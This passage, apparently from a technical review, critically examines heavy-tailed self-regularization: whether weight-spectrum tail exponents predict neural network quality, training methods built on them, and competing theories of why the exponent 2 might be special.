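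They also calculated how well each measure tracked the BLEU score from epoch to epoch as every network trained. The best measure was the rate λ of an exponential curve, exp(−λx), fitted to the tail. The second best was the rate of the exponential cut-off in a truncated power law. This second measure tracked the BLEU score even in networks that overfitted, which is encouraging because heavy tails can also come from memorized noise. Neither measure is a power-law exponent, but the result suggests that the steepness of the tail carries information about quality whether or not the tail follows a power law.

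When only the amount of training data varied, several shape measures ranked the networks almost perfectly. Norms did nearly as well once Yang and colleagues divided them by the square root of the number of training examples, but someone who didn't train the networks may not know that number.

Simpson's paradox appeared again when Yang and colleagues included networks trained at very high learning rates. Within most groups, a heavier tail still went with a better score, but the trend across all networks reversed. They recommend excluding such poorly trained networks, but someone who has only a model's weights can't do this because they don't know the model's quality. They also argue that if a quantity should rise with quality under a theory but sometimes falls, the theory is incomplete, however strong the correlation. They make this argument about norms, but it applies equally to α.

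Finally, they tested the measures on 51 published transformers, including the BERT, GPT2 and T5 families. They assumed that larger models in a family are better, so they checked whether each measure could rank the models in each family by size. Shape measures mostly did better than norms, but none had a particularly strong rank correlation.

In a set of 24 small BERT models with four widths and six depths, the cut-off rate that had tracked translation quality so well correctly ranked wider models higher but wrongly ranked shallower ones higher too. Plain power-law measures also did better than truncated ones on the published models, the reverse of the result for the translation networks. Yang and colleagues suggest that long training on large datasets makes a power law the more natural fit, which is plausible, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

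### Tests by other groups

Most of the favourable evidence comes from the developers of HT-SR and their collaborators. Martin and Mahoney co-wrote the translation study and the two earlier ones. Yaoqing Yang, who led the translation study, also worked on all three training and pruning methods described below. Liam Hodgkinson, also a co-author of the translation study, helped write the 2026 free-energy theory, which includes new correlations.

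Martin and colleagues cite two early-2020 papers by other groups as confirmation that much about a model's quality can be learned from its weights alone. Those papers covered smaller models and a narrower range of tasks, and this conclusion could hold even if the useful information came from properties of the weights other than the tail exponent.

Studies that did not set out to support HT-SR have often found exceptions, including Meng and Yao's overfitted networks, the Leipzig group's comparison of rich and lazy learning, and the 2026 LayerNorm experiment. These exceptions show that α can mislead, but they provide little evidence of how often it does so among ordinary published models. A more direct check would repeat the 2021 comparison on newly chosen models, with the measure fixed in advance and the failures included.

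### Setting learning rates by α

Correlations among trained models can't show whether a heavier tail improves a network or only accompanies something else that does. Experiments that adjust training based on the tail exponent α test this more directly.

Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Temperature Balancing, Layer-wise Weight Analysis, and Neural Network Training*, gave each layer its own learning rate. They treated layers with a small α as relatively overtrained and layers with a large α as relatively undertrained, so they slowed down the former and sped up the latter. Once per epoch, their method, TempBalance, fits α to the top half of each layer's spectrum and sets the layer's learning rate to

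η · [s₁ + (s₂ − s₁) · (α − α_min)/(α_max − α_min)].

Here η is the ordinary learning rate, and α_min and α_max are the smallest and largest exponents in the network. The limits s₁ and s₂ usually worked best at about 0.5 and 1.5. If the exponents run from 2 to 6 and η is 0.1, a layer with α = 2 gets a rate of 0.05, one with α = 3 gets 0.075, and one with α = 6 gets 0.15.

The main baseline was SGD with a single learning rate that falls gradually during training. Zhou and colleagues tuned the initial rate for this baseline and averaged results over five random seeds. TempBalance gave higher test accuracy in every setting they tried, across three families of image networks and four datasets. In almost every case, it also beat a method that penalizes large spectral norms. Combining the two methods worked best. The extra computation added about 6% to the training time of one network.

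Zhou and colleagues put other measures into the same formula, since any sensible way of treating layers differently might also help. Both the spectral norm and weighted alpha gave lower accuracy than α. TempBalance also did better than LARS, which sets each layer's learning rate from the ratio of the size of its weights to the size of its updates. These comparisons suggest that α is a good way to decide which layers should learn faster. An even more direct control would shuffle the same learning rates randomly among the layers.

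This success does not depend on the absolute values of α, however, because adding 10 to every exponent, or doubling them all, would leave the learning rates unchanged. The experiments therefore don't support the idea that α = 2 is optimal. They also don't require a good power-law fit. Choosing the start of the tail by the best fit, as WeightWatcher does, gave lower accuracy and took longer to compute than always using the median eigenvalue.

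Using the top half of the spectrum also makes the method sensitive to matrix shape, since taller matrices have larger exponents even when their entries are pure noise. A tall layer can therefore get a higher learning rate before it has learned anything, and some of the method's benefit could come from treating tall and square layers differently.

### Pruning layers by α

*AlphaPruning* (2024) applies HT-SR to trained large language models. It uses the spectra to decide how much to prune from each layer, whereas pruning methods often remove the same share of weights from every layer. The reasoning is similar to TempBalance's. A layer with a light tail has supposedly learned less, so removing more of its weights should do less damage.

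Uniform pruning is a natural baseline for such a method but a weak test of α. Layers of a language model differ in how much pruning they tolerate, so many uneven schemes could beat a uniform one. Showing that the exponent is responsible for the improvement would require comparing it with other ways of ranking layers while removing the same total number of weights.

### Giving the training steps a heavier tail

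The two previous methods measure α and respond to it. *HTMuon* is instead designed to make the tails heavier. It modifies Muon, a recent training method used for large language models such as Kimi K2.

Muon starts each step with a matrix that averages recent gradients. It keeps the matrix's singular vectors but sets all its singular values to about 1, so every direction gets equal weight. Pang, Fang and colleagues, who developed HTMuon, argue that this gives too much weight to directions that are mostly noise and leads to lighter tails in the trained weights. HTMuon instead raises each singular value to the power 0.125. If two directions have singular values of 100 and 1, gradient descent with momentum moves the weights 100 times as far in the first as in the second. Muon moves them equally far in both, and HTMuon moves them about 1.8 times as far in the first.

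The team trained language models of four sizes on web text and measured perplexity, for which lower is better.

| Parameters | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon | Gain over Muon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 | 0.92 |
| 135 million | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 | 0.98 |
| 350 million | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 | 0.02 |
| 1 billion | 15.11 | 14.33 | 14.17 | 0.16 |

For the largest model, the team used HTMuon only at every fifth step to save time. The gains are clear in the two small models. When the team retrained them on other hardware, the perplexities changed by no more than 0.08, so the gain of 0.02 at 350 million parameters is probably indistinguishable from zero. Image classifiers improved only slightly. For example, a small vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 71.02% to 71.16%.

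HTMuon is also slower than Muon. The full version took 2.46 hours to train the smallest model, compared with 0.67 hours for Muon. With the extra time, the Muon model could have been trained on more text. A faster approximation of HTMuon, applied at every fifth step, took 0.71 hours and kept a gain of 0.34.

HTMuon produced weights with a smaller α in most layers, as intended, but it also reduced their spectral and Frobenius norms. If Muon makes its updates too large in noisy directions, shrinking those updates could improve the model directly, with the heavier tail as a by-product.

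To isolate the effect of the tail, the team tried a variant that replaces the data's singular values with a fixed sequence in which the k-th largest value is k^(−0.25). It improved on Muon by 0.28 in the smallest model and 0.58 in the next, or about 30% and 60% of HTMuon's gains. Unequal steps can therefore help even when their sizes don't depend on the data. But the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the tail from the effect of reducing the weight on noisy directions, because the variant still gives the weakest directions the smallest steps.

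The size of the exponents makes a simple "heavier is better" account doubtful. If the k-th singular value falls as k^(−s), the k-th eigenvalue falls as k^(−2s). The number of eigenvalues above λ is then proportional to λ^(−1/(2s)), and the density falls one power faster, so

α = 1 + 1/(2s).

The fixed sequence has s = 0.25, so α = 3. Raising singular values to the power p replaces s with sp. If the original matrix had α = 2 (s = 0.5), HTMuon's steps would have α = 9. Their tail would be heavier than that of Muon's flat spectrum but much lighter than that of the fixed sequence, which gave worse results. This comparison depends on the assumed value of s, since HTMuon's steps would have a heavier tail than the fixed sequence if s were above 2.

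Varying p gives more direct evidence because a larger p always makes a given step's tail heavier. On GPT-2 small, perplexity fell from 22.46 with Muon (p = 0) to 22.20 at p = 0.125, then rose to 22.49 at p = 0.2 and 22.83 at p = 0.25.

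## Theories of why the tail should predict quality

Tail exponents have tracked quality in some comparisons but not in others, and a good theory would explain when to expect each result. There are two theories, both from researchers who work on HT-SR. According to SETOL, the semi-empirical theory of learning, which is based on statistical mechanics, a layer works best when α is about 2. The free-energy theory of Wilson and colleagues is based on Bayesian statistics and leads to a different measure. The two theories differ on which shape of spectrum is best.

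### The trained layer as a teacher

"Semi-empirical" is a term from nuclear physics and quantum chemistry, where researchers derive the form of an equation and measure some of its quantities. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) uses the measured spectrum of a trained layer in such an equation to estimate how much the layer contributes to accuracy on new data.

Martin and Hinrichs start from the student–teacher setup, which Kothapalli and colleagues also used. Physicists have long studied a version in which both networks are simple enough that one can calculate how often a typical student will disagree with the teacher on new inputs. Martin and Hinrichs replace that model's weight vectors with matrices. They use the trained layer W as the teacher and other matrices that could reproduce its outputs as the students. They define a network's quality as one minus its average error on new data,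 and approximate it by multiplying the qualities of the individual layers.

Calculating a layer's quality requires an average over all students, in which a student counts for more the better it matches the teacher. Two approximations from physics make this feasible. The annealed approximation averages over datasets before taking a logarithm instead of afterwards, and the high-temperature approximation lets students fit the examples only loosely. Changing variables from the student's weights to its correlation matrix A then leaves an integral over A. The exponent of the integrand has two terms, which are (up to constants)

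c · Tr(TᵀAT) + ½ · log det A.

In the first term, T is the teacher and c grows with the number of examples. This term gives more weight to students whose correlations line up with the trained layer. The second term comes from the change of variables and measures the volume of weight matrices that share the same A. For very large matrices, the integral depends on the teacher only through its eigenvalues.

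The layer's squared quality is a sum over a retained set of large eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue λᵢ contributes the area under the R-transform, R(z), between the start of the set and λᵢ. The R-transform is a function from random matrix theory that encodes the spectrum, and its series expansion begins with the mean and variance of the eigenvalues. In practice, it has to be derived from a model of the tail. Martin and Hinrichs try several models, which they describe as heuristic. One of these gives weighted alpha (α̂) in the special case of ideal learning.

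SETOL's choice of teacher is a weak point. In the original model, the teacher is the true rule, so agreeing with it means being right, but SETOL's teacher is whatever the layer has learned. Students could agree just as closely with a layer trained on shuffled labels. The calculation never compares the layer with correct answers, so the theory needs a separate argument that a layer that is easy to reproduce will also be accurate on new data.

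### Eigenvalues that multiply to one

To choose the retained set, Martin and Hinrichs rescale the whole spectrum so that its mean is 1, then add eigenvalues from the largest down until their product is 1, or equivalently until their logarithms sum to zero. They call this the ERG condition. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (Martin, 2026) calls it the trace-log condition.

Suppose a layer's rescaled eigenvalues are 4, 2, 0.5, 0.25, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.05, which have a mean of 1. The product of the first two is 8, of the first three 4, and of the first four 1, so the set contains the first four eigenvalues. The layer stretches two of these four directions and shrinks the other two by amounts that cancel, so it leaves volumes in the space they span unchanged. The rescaling is necessary because the overall size of a layer's weights is partly arbitrary, as the example with ReLU units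 showed.

Every spectrum has such a set, to within one eigenvalue. Because the eigenvalues have a mean of 1, the largest is at least 1, so the running sum of logarithms starts at zero or above. A geometric mean can't exceed an arithmetic mean, so the sum over the whole spectrum is zero or below. The running sum must therefore reach or cross zero somewhere, whether or not the matrix has been trained, so the condition alone cannot detect learning. But comparing where the set starts with where a separate fit places the start of the power-law tail could be informative. Martin and Hinrichs propose that a layer is ideal when the two starting points agree and α is 2.

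### Why the exponent should be 2

The value 2 first came from observation. Martin supports it with two arguments about the average retained eigenvalue, which the paper calls the spectral energy.

One argument counts how much of this energy lies in each part of the tail. If the density is Cλ^(−α), the eigenvalues between Λ and 2Λ contribute

∫ λ · Cλ^(−α) dλ, taken from Λ to 2Λ.

When α = 2, the eigenvalues between Λ and 2Λ contribute C·ln 2 to the total energy for every Λ, because each doubling band contains half as many eigenvalues as the one below it, but they are twice as large on average. When α = 3, each band contributes half as much as the one below it, so the largest eigenvalues add little to the total. When α = 1.5, each band contributes about 1.41 times as much as the one below it, so the largest eigenvalues dominate.

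Martin interprets this using the renormalization group, a method from physics for studying systems with structure at many scales. Physicists repeatedly remove the finest detail, rescale what is left and see how the description of the system changes. A description that stops changing is a fixed point, and a quantity that stays the same across scales is marginal. Martin treats removing a layer's smallest eigenvalues as one such step. The energy per band is then marginal at α = 2, and Martin proposes that good layers approach a fixed point there. Martin acknowledges that any power law looks the same at every scale, so scale invariance alone does not distinguish α = 2 from other exponents.

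The other argument concerns self-averaging. A quantity self-averages if its value in one large system is close to its average over many such systems. A sum can fail to do this if a few terms dominate it. In an ideal power-law tail, the k-th largest eigenvalue is roughly the largest one divided by k^(1/(α−1)). Dividing the largest eigenvalue by the sum of these values gives its approximate share of the total.

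| α | k-th largest, relative to the largest | Share of the largest, 1,000 eigenvalues | Share of the largest, 1,000,000 eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/k² | 61% | 61% |
| 2 | 1/k | 13% | 7% |
| 3 | 1/√k | 1.6% | 0.05% |

The share falls quickly as the layer grows if α is above 2, but doesn't fall at all if α is below 2. Martin infers that a layer with α below 2 depends on a few directions that may reflect accidents of the training sample, while a layer with α well above 2 has learned too little. The best layer would have learned as much correlation as possible without α falling below 2.

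The arithmetic is right, but a dominant direction is not necessarily unreliable. Self-averaging concerns variation between samples, and a dominant direction could be the same in every sample. In the experiments of Kothapalli and colleagues, the teacher's output depended on a single direction, so a student that concentrated on that direction was learning the right thing.

The exponent 2 also depends on a simplification. Martin expands the layer's squared quality as a series and keeps only the first term, which involves the mean eigenvalue. The next term involves the mean squared eigenvalue, for which the balanced exponent is 3. For a tail with α = 2, the neglected term is not small. If the largest eigenvalue is 100 times the smallest and the tail is scaled to satisfy the trace-log condition, the first term is about 3.2 and the second about 86. If the theory kept both terms, there would be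 no obvious reason to place the boundary at 2.

### Which steps are derived

Martin is fairly explicit about the standing of each claim. The table follows the two papers' own descriptions.

| Step | Standing |
|---|---|
| A network's quality is the product of its layers' qualities | Approximation |
| A layer's quality depends only on its eigenvalues | Derivation for very large matrices, using the annealed and high-temperature approximations |
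| The logarithms of the retained eigenvalues sum to zero | Derivation according to Martin, but see below |
| Truncating the spectrum acts as a renormalization-group step | Working procedure, not a formal map |
| The best layers have α near 2 | Observation, supported by the two arguments above |
| The retained set and the fitted tail coincide near α = 2 | Observation without a proof |

It is unclear whether the third step is derived or assumed. Martin says that SETOL derives the trace-log condition, but also writes in the same paper that SETOL assumes a network near its best state satisfies it. Martin and Hinrichs present the condition as one of two simplifying assumptions. The change of variables produces a log-determinant, but requiring it to be zero is a further choice, which Martin justifies as a way to remove arbitrary scale.

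The theory therefore offers reasons why an observed exponent might be special, but it does not derive HT-SR's central claim that the best exponent is 2.

### Tests of the special value

Martin checked the last row of the table on 30 small networks trained to read handwritten digits, with six learning rates and five random seeds. The test compares the number of eigenvalues in the retained set with the number in the fitted tail. The retained set was larger in all 57 hidden layers with α of at least 2 and smaller in the three with α below 2. At the highest learning rate, the first layers had an average α of 2.004, and the two counts differed by at most 13. One pair differed by only three, in tails of roughly 160 eigenvalues.

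This striking regularity depends on how the eigenvalues are scaled. By the maximum-likelihood formula, a tail with α = 2 has a geometric mean e times its starting value. If the eigenvalues are divided by their mean, the tail's logarithms sum to zero only when the tail starts at 1/e, or about 37%, of that mean. Martin used this scaling and found that the tail's average logarithm was −0.005. Under two other scaling conventions, the average was −4.2 and −10.9. Martin calls the reason for the agreement an open question, and in other models the two counts can differ by as many as 50.

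The same layers did not have the balanced energy that the scale-counting argument relies on. Martin divided each tail into four bands of equal logarithmic width. The bands carried 0.79, 0.64, 0.76 and 1.80 times the average energy per band, so the top band had more than twice as much as any other. Martin suggests that sampling effects, the finite upper end of the tail or departures from a power law could explain the imbalance.

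A stronger test is to push α to 2 and see whether the network improves. Martin's training add-on WW-PGD does this by reshaping the top of each layer's spectrum after every epoch. In a three-layer digit classifier trained with AdamW alone, the first layer's α stayed below 2 for most of the 35 epochs, which is a sign of overfitting according to the theory. The add-on brought α close to 2 in all three layers, but test accuracy ended close to or slightly below that of AdamW alone. In a related run, training with Muon left two layers near α = 4 after 20 epochs and reached about the same accuracy as AdamW. On this task, α could vary widely without much effect on accuracy. Martin also reports preliminary experiments in which the add-on restored test accuracy to a network that had overfitted after very long training. If this result holds up, it would be better evidence for the theory.

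Exponents can also change without affecting performance. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, trained 100 networks with five hidden layers on the same digits. The networks averaged 96.8% accuracy, with a mean α between 3.8 and 4.8 in each layer, well above 2. The researchers then reset one layer at a time to its initial weights. Many networks kept their accuracy, particularly when the third, fourth or fifth layer was reset, although that layer's α often moved far outside the range of 2 to 6 that HT-SR associates with good training.

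This is awkward for SETOL because the theory multiplies the layers' qualities together, so resetting one layer to noise should lower the product whatever the other layers do. A defender could reply that the product is only an approximation and that recognizing digits is too easy a task to need every layer. The theory could then still hold for the layers the network relies on, but the team found that α could not distinguish those layers from ones the network could do without.

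### A free energy from the final layer

Wilson and colleagues start from a standard question in Bayesian statistics: how probable does a model make the observed data before anyone fits its parameters? As in the HTMP model, they separate a network's features from the weights of its last layer. They hold the features fixed, draw the last layer's weights from a normal distribution and ask how probable the training targets are. The Bayes free energy is the negative logarithm of that probability. Lower values are better because they mean the features make the correct answers more probable.

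As stated, this calculation needs the training data. The case of one feature φ, one weight w and one target y shows how to remove it. If w has variance 1/r, then φw has variance φ²/r, and the free energy of y is

½ log(2π/r) + log|φ| + r·y²/(2φ²).

Now suppose that the network fits its target exactly, so that w = y/φ. The last term becomes r·w²/2. Because φ = y/w, the middle term becomes log|y| − log|w|. The feature has disappeared. The term log|y| is the same for every model trained on the same data, so it cancels in a comparison, leaving

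(r/2)·w² − log|w| + ½ log(2π/r).

The proof for a whole layer takes the same steps with matrices. It assumes that the network fits its training targets perfectly and that the last layer has the smallest weights that do so. Let A be the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and G their geometric mean. The free energy per output is then

F = (r/2)·A − ½ log G + ½ log(2π/r).

The number r is the regularizer. It sets how small the weights should be, and the user has to choose it. Setting the derivative of F with respect to r to zero gives the best value, r = 1/A. Substituting this back gives

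**F = ½ log(A/G) + a constant,**

where the constant is (1 + log 2π)/2, or about 1.42. At the best regularizer, the overall size of the weights no longer matters, and the free energy measures only how uneven the eigenvalues are.

The quantity log(A/G) is directly linked to SETOL. If the eigenvalues have a mean of 1, it equals minus their average logarithm. Wilson and colleagues sum the logarithms over the whole spectrum, whereas SETOL sums them over only the largest eigenvalues, with the cutoff placed where the sum is zero.

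### The even spectrum wins

Two spectra with four eigenvalues show what the formula favours.

| Eigenvalues | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | ½ log(A/G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 3.25 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.37 |

The uneven spectrum, which has one large eigenvalue above the rest, scores worse by about 0.37. A perfectly flat spectrum always has the lowest free energy, because the arithmetic mean equals the geometric mean only when all the eigenvalues are equal. This is surprising for a theory meant to explain why heavy tails go with good models.

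Wilson and colleagues connect their measure to heavy tails through the HTMP family of spectra from *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality*. Besides κ, the strength of the repulsion between eigenvalues, the family has a parameter β that sets how soon an exponential factor cuts off the tail. Their main theorem applies when the smallest eigenvalue is close to zero and has two parts:

1. For a fixed κ, the free energy has a single minimum, at κ/β = 2γ/r, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's sides.
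2. If κ/β stays at that value, the free energy falls steadily as κ rises.

The paper calls κ/β the "heaviness" of the spectrum because raising κ alone or lowering β alone pushes the upper end outwards. Read this way, the theorem implies that there is a best heaviness and that raising κ helps once a model has reached it. The moments of the distribution, which the paper also derives, suggest that this is less like HT-SR than it sounds.

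The mean eigenvalue of an HTMP spectrum is κ/(2γβ), so the "heaviness" κ/β is 2γ times the mean. Doubling every eigenvalue doubles the heaviness without changing the shape of the spectrum or the exponent α. The first part of the theorem is therefore about the size of the weights, and its optimum is where the mean eigenvalue equals 1/r.

In the second part, κ/β is fixed, so the mean is too, and only the shape can change. From the first two moments, the variance divided by the squared mean is

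γ·(1 + 2/κ).

This falls as κ rises. With γ = 1/2, it is 1.5 at κ = 1, 1.0 at κ = 2 and 0.67 at κ = 6, and it approaches 0.5, the value for the Marchenko–Pastur law. Raising κ at a fixed ratio therefore narrows the spectrum and lightens its tail, which improves the free energy in the theorem.

Wilson and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the free energy is lowest in the limit where the spectrum follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. They point out that untrained weights have that spectrum but do not fit the training data, so the derivation doesn't apply to them. Among networks that do fit, the measure gives the best scores to those closest to the random baseline.

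That position is coherent, because learning a task forces a layer away from randomness, and a network that learns it with less distortion may have better features. But it reverses the usual reading of HT-SR, since a heavy tail would be an unwanted side effect of fitting the data rather than a sign of quality. Good models would have heavy tails only where learning more requires moving further from randomness. That would fit the findings of Meng and Yao, whose hardest and noisiest tasks produced the heaviest tails.

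### How well the free energy ranks models

The derivation covers only the last layer of a network that predicts numbers and fits its training data exactly. Wilson and colleagues tested the formula well beyond those conditions. They computed it for two families of language models and for the image classifiers in torchvision, a public library, and compared the results with test accuracy. Lower free energy should mean higher accuracy, so the theory predicts a negative rank correlation between the two.

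| Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Image classifiers, except those with dropout and vision transformers | −0.71 |
| Pythia, six language models | −0.66 |
| Qwen3.5, six language models | −0.77 |

All three correlations have the predicted sign. But with only six models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 in absolute value to be significant at the 5% level, and neither language family's does. Two unrelated rankings of six models would show a correlation at least as strong as Qwen3.5's, in either direction, about one time in ten. The models in each family also differ greatly in size, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters for Pythia and from 2 billion to 397 billion for Qwen3.5. Ranking them by size would probably predict accuracy better. The paper also notes that foundation models often do not reach zero training loss, which the derivation requires.

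The result for image classifiers is based on more models but excludes two classes in which the measure failed. The table compares this measure with the HT-SR measures, for which smaller values should also go with higher accuracy.

| Image classifiers | Free energy | Average α | Weighted alpha (α̂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, DenseNet and VGG, older weights | +0.48 | +0.54 | −0.87 |
| Current weights, without dropout models and vision transformers | −0.71 | +0.58 | +0.53 |
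| Models with dropout before the last layer | 0.00 | −0.08 | −0.45 |
| Vision transformers | +0.14 | +0.77 | +0.07 |

No measure has the predicted sign in every row. Weighted alpha predicted quality very well on the older weights, which Martin and colleagues used in 2021, but its correlation had the wrong sign on the current weights in the second row. For the ResNets, the correlation weakened from −1.00 to −0.20 when the library replaced the weights with better-trained ones. Wilson and colleagues suggest that dropout prevents complex correlations from forming in the last layer, and that dividing a vision transformer into features and a last layer may be too crude. Both explanations are plausible, but Wilson and colleagues proposed them after the failures.

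The width of the last layer may explain some of the −0.71 correlation. For a last layer with random weights and 1,000 outputs, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives ½ log(A/G) ≈ 0.46 with 1,024 input features and 0.15 with 2,048. An untrained network with a wider last layer would therefore get a much lower, and so better, score. If more accurate architectures tend to have wider last layers, the measure would correlate with accuracy even if it contained no information about training. Comparing only networks with last layers of the same shape would remove this effect.

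Wilson and colleagues also followed single networks during training, when the shape of each matrix stays constant. For two ResNet50 networks, the correlations between free energy and test loss were 0.93 and 0.98. To get these correlations, the team had to set the regularizer r from the epoch with the lowest test loss, which cannot be identified without test data. Choosing the best r separately at each epoch gave a very poor correlation.

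This choice of r builds in much of the agreement. With r fixed at 1/A*, where A* is the mean eigenvalue at the chosen epoch, the terms of F that depend on size are A/(2A*) − ½ log A, and their sum is smallest when the mean eigenvalue A equals A*. If A drifts steadily during training while the shape changes little, F must reach its lowest point near the chosen epoch. The ResNets drifted this way, with κ roughly constant while κ/β fell. The finding that test loss was lowest when κ/β reached its optimum is therefore close to a restatement of how the team chose r.

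A ResNet18 trained on shuffled labels could not learn anything that generalizes, yet its free energy still had a correlation of 0.82 with test loss. The team takes this as evidence that the framework is robust. It also means that a strong correlation during training does not show that the measure detects useful learning.

The language models are better evidence, because for them the correlation also held when r was chosen separately at each step. It was 0.99 in Pythia-1B and 0.97 in Pythia-12B. At the best r, a falling free energy means a falling A/G, so the eigenvalues of the output layer became more even as the models improved. This supports the formula and counts against "heavier is better", at least in that layer. Results elsewhere in the network varied. Every deeper layer of a ResNet50 had a correlation above 0.9, with r again taken from the best epoch, but the correlation was strongly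 negative in most of Pythia-12B's query–key matrices, which help determine how much weight the model gives each part of a text.

### An experiment that could decide

For a layer whose α is above 2, SETOL predicts that making the tail heavier will help until α falls to 2, while the free-energy theory predicts that it will hurt if the mean eigenvalue and the fit to the training data stay the same. Below 2, both theories predict that a heavier tail will hurt.

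SETOL and the free-energy theory also disagree about small eigenvalues. SETOL's quality formula leaves out all eigenvalues below the retained set, and Martin reports that deleting them preserves test accuracy when α is near 2. In the free-energy theory, small eigenvalues strongly affect the free energy F. Lowering the smallest 100 of 1,000 eigenvalues from 0.02 to 0.0002 changes a mean of 1 by only 0.2%, but it raises F by 0.23. The deletion experiments of Staats and colleagues fit SETOL in image classifiers, where most small singular values were dispensable, but not in some transformer matrices. Deleting values after training is not a fair test of the free-energy theory, though, because a truncated layer no longer meets the theory's assumptions.

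A fairer test fixes the spectrum before training. Any matrix can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and U and V hold the singular vectors. Mason-Williams and colleagues kept Σ constant and trained only U and V, with α set to 2–6, 10–12 or 18–20 in every layer. They conclude from these and related experiments that a good average α does not cause good generalization.

The same method could separate the two theories if every network had the same mean eigenvalue and reached the same training loss.

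| Change to the fixed spectrum | SETOL predicts | Free energy predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Tail exponent lowered from 3 to 2 | better test performance | worse |
| Tail exponent lowered from 2 to 1.5 | worse | worse |
| Smallest eigenvalues lowered, tail unchanged | little change | worse |

The first and third rows are the informative ones. The task would have to be harder than reading digits, since networks do well on digits with almost any α. If test performance did not depend on the fixed spectrum at all, neither theory would describe a cause of quality. Either measure could still correlate with quality in ordinary training, where the optimizer shapes the eigenvalues and singular vectors together.

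## What eigenvalues cannot show about organization

A spectrum records a weight matrix's singular values but not its singular vectors. A 4,000 by 1,000 layer has four million weights but only 1,000 singular values, so the other 3,999,000 degrees of freedom are in the singular vectors. No analysis of the spectrum alone can recover anything that depends on those vectors.

### Equal spectra, different functions

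The 2 by 2 identity matrix, with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), returns its input unchanged. The permutation matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the two numbers. Both matrices have singular values 1 and 1, so any measure computed only from the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squared singular values of the weight matrix W, gives them the same score.

Suppose a classifier labels 95% of photographs correctly, and someone reorders its outputs so that every class takes another's place. It now mislabels every photograph it used to get right, so its accuracy is at most 5%. But reordering the rows of the last weight matrix changes no eigenvalue, so the tail exponent α, weighted alpha and the free energy all stay the same.

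A defender of HT-SR can reply that ordinary training would never leave a network in this state, because its loss would be very high. The same gradients shape the singular values and the singular vectors, so among networks trained in the same way, the spectrum may carry indirect information about the vectors. This reply is good for networks that differ only in, say, training time, but weaker when the data differ, since the same training method can also produce heavy tails from noisy data.

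### Equal functions, different spectra

A layer's eigenvalues can change without changing what the network computes. For example, a layer of two ReLU units might have the identity as its weight matrix W. Multiplying the first unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes the eigenvalues of WᵀW from (1, 1) to (100, 1), but the network's output stays the same for every input. An input of 3 becomes 30 inside the unit, and the smaller outgoing weights cancel the increase. A negative input still gives zero.

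Dinh and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this property of ReLU units to challenge a different measure of quality, the flatness of the loss. Many researchers believed that networks generalize well when their loss is flat, meaning that it barely rises when the weights change slightly. Dinh and colleagues showed that rescaling can make the loss around a trained network arbitrarily sharp without changing any output. They rescaled whole layers, which changes the size of a spectrum but not its shape. Rescaling single units also changes the shape, and therefore α.

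Suppose an untrained layer has 1,000 ReLU units whose incoming weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, so that all its eigenvalues equal 1. If we multiply the k-th unit's incoming weights by √(1000/k) and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, the network still computes exactly the same function. But the layer's eigenvalues become 1000/k, which is a power-law tail with α = 2, the ideal exponent according to SETOL.

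Attention layers, which transformers use to relate different parts of a text, have even more freedom of this kind. Each attention head has a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K, and only their product W_Q·W_Kᵀ affects which parts of the text the head attends to. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W_Q with W_Q·G and W_K with W_K·(G⁻¹)ᵀ leaves the product unchanged. A suitable G can give W_Q almost any singular values. The same holds for the value and output matrices, which determine what the head passes on. Nguyen and Montúfar prove in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) that, near typical weights, these are the only changes to an attention layer that preserve its function.

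Reordering the heads also preserves the function, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) notes, but it doesn't change the eigenvalues of a matrix that contains all the heads. Many models encode word positions by rotating the queries and keys, which restricts the choice of G for them. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that one can still multiply a head's query weights by a constant and divide its key weights by the same constant. Using different constants in different heads changes the shape of the combined query matrix's spectrum.

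### Why training rarely rescales a network

The best reply is that a possible rescaling is not one that training would produce. Let w be the incoming weights of a ReLU unit, v its outgoing weights and L the loss. Multiplying w by c and dividing v by c never changes L, so the derivative of L with respect to c is zero. At c = 1, this gives

w·∇_w L = v·∇_v L.

Gradient flow is an idealized form of training with infinitely small steps. Under it, |w|² changes at the rate −2w·∇_w L and |v|² at the rate −2v·∇_v L. The two rates are equal, so

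**|w|² − |v|² stays constant.**

If w and v both have length 1 in the two-unit example, the difference between their squared lengths is 0 before the rescaling and 100 − 0.01 = 99.99 after it. Gradient flow that starts from a balanced network therefore can't reach the rescaled one. Nguyen and Montúfar prove the corresponding law for attention, where W_QᵀW_Q − W_KᵀW_K stays constant. The law doesn't constrain rotations of the paired matrices, but these don't change eigenvalues.

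The same law makes the final spectrum depend on the initial weights. Two weights, u and v, trained to multiply an input by 4 must end with uv = 4. If u² − v² starts at 0, training ends at u = v = 2. If it starts at 15, training ends at u = 4 and v = 1. The two networks compute the same function, but the first weight's eigenvalue, u², is 4 in one and 16 in the other. A comparison between models with different initializations can therefore show a difference unrelated to what they learned.

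Real training takes finite steps, and Adam's updates don't follow the conservation law. Nguyen and Montúfar found that a language model trained with SGD could learn while approximately conserving these quantities, though conservation could deteriorate in some parts of the model during long training. Weight decay strengthens the reply because it shrinks any imbalance towards zero.

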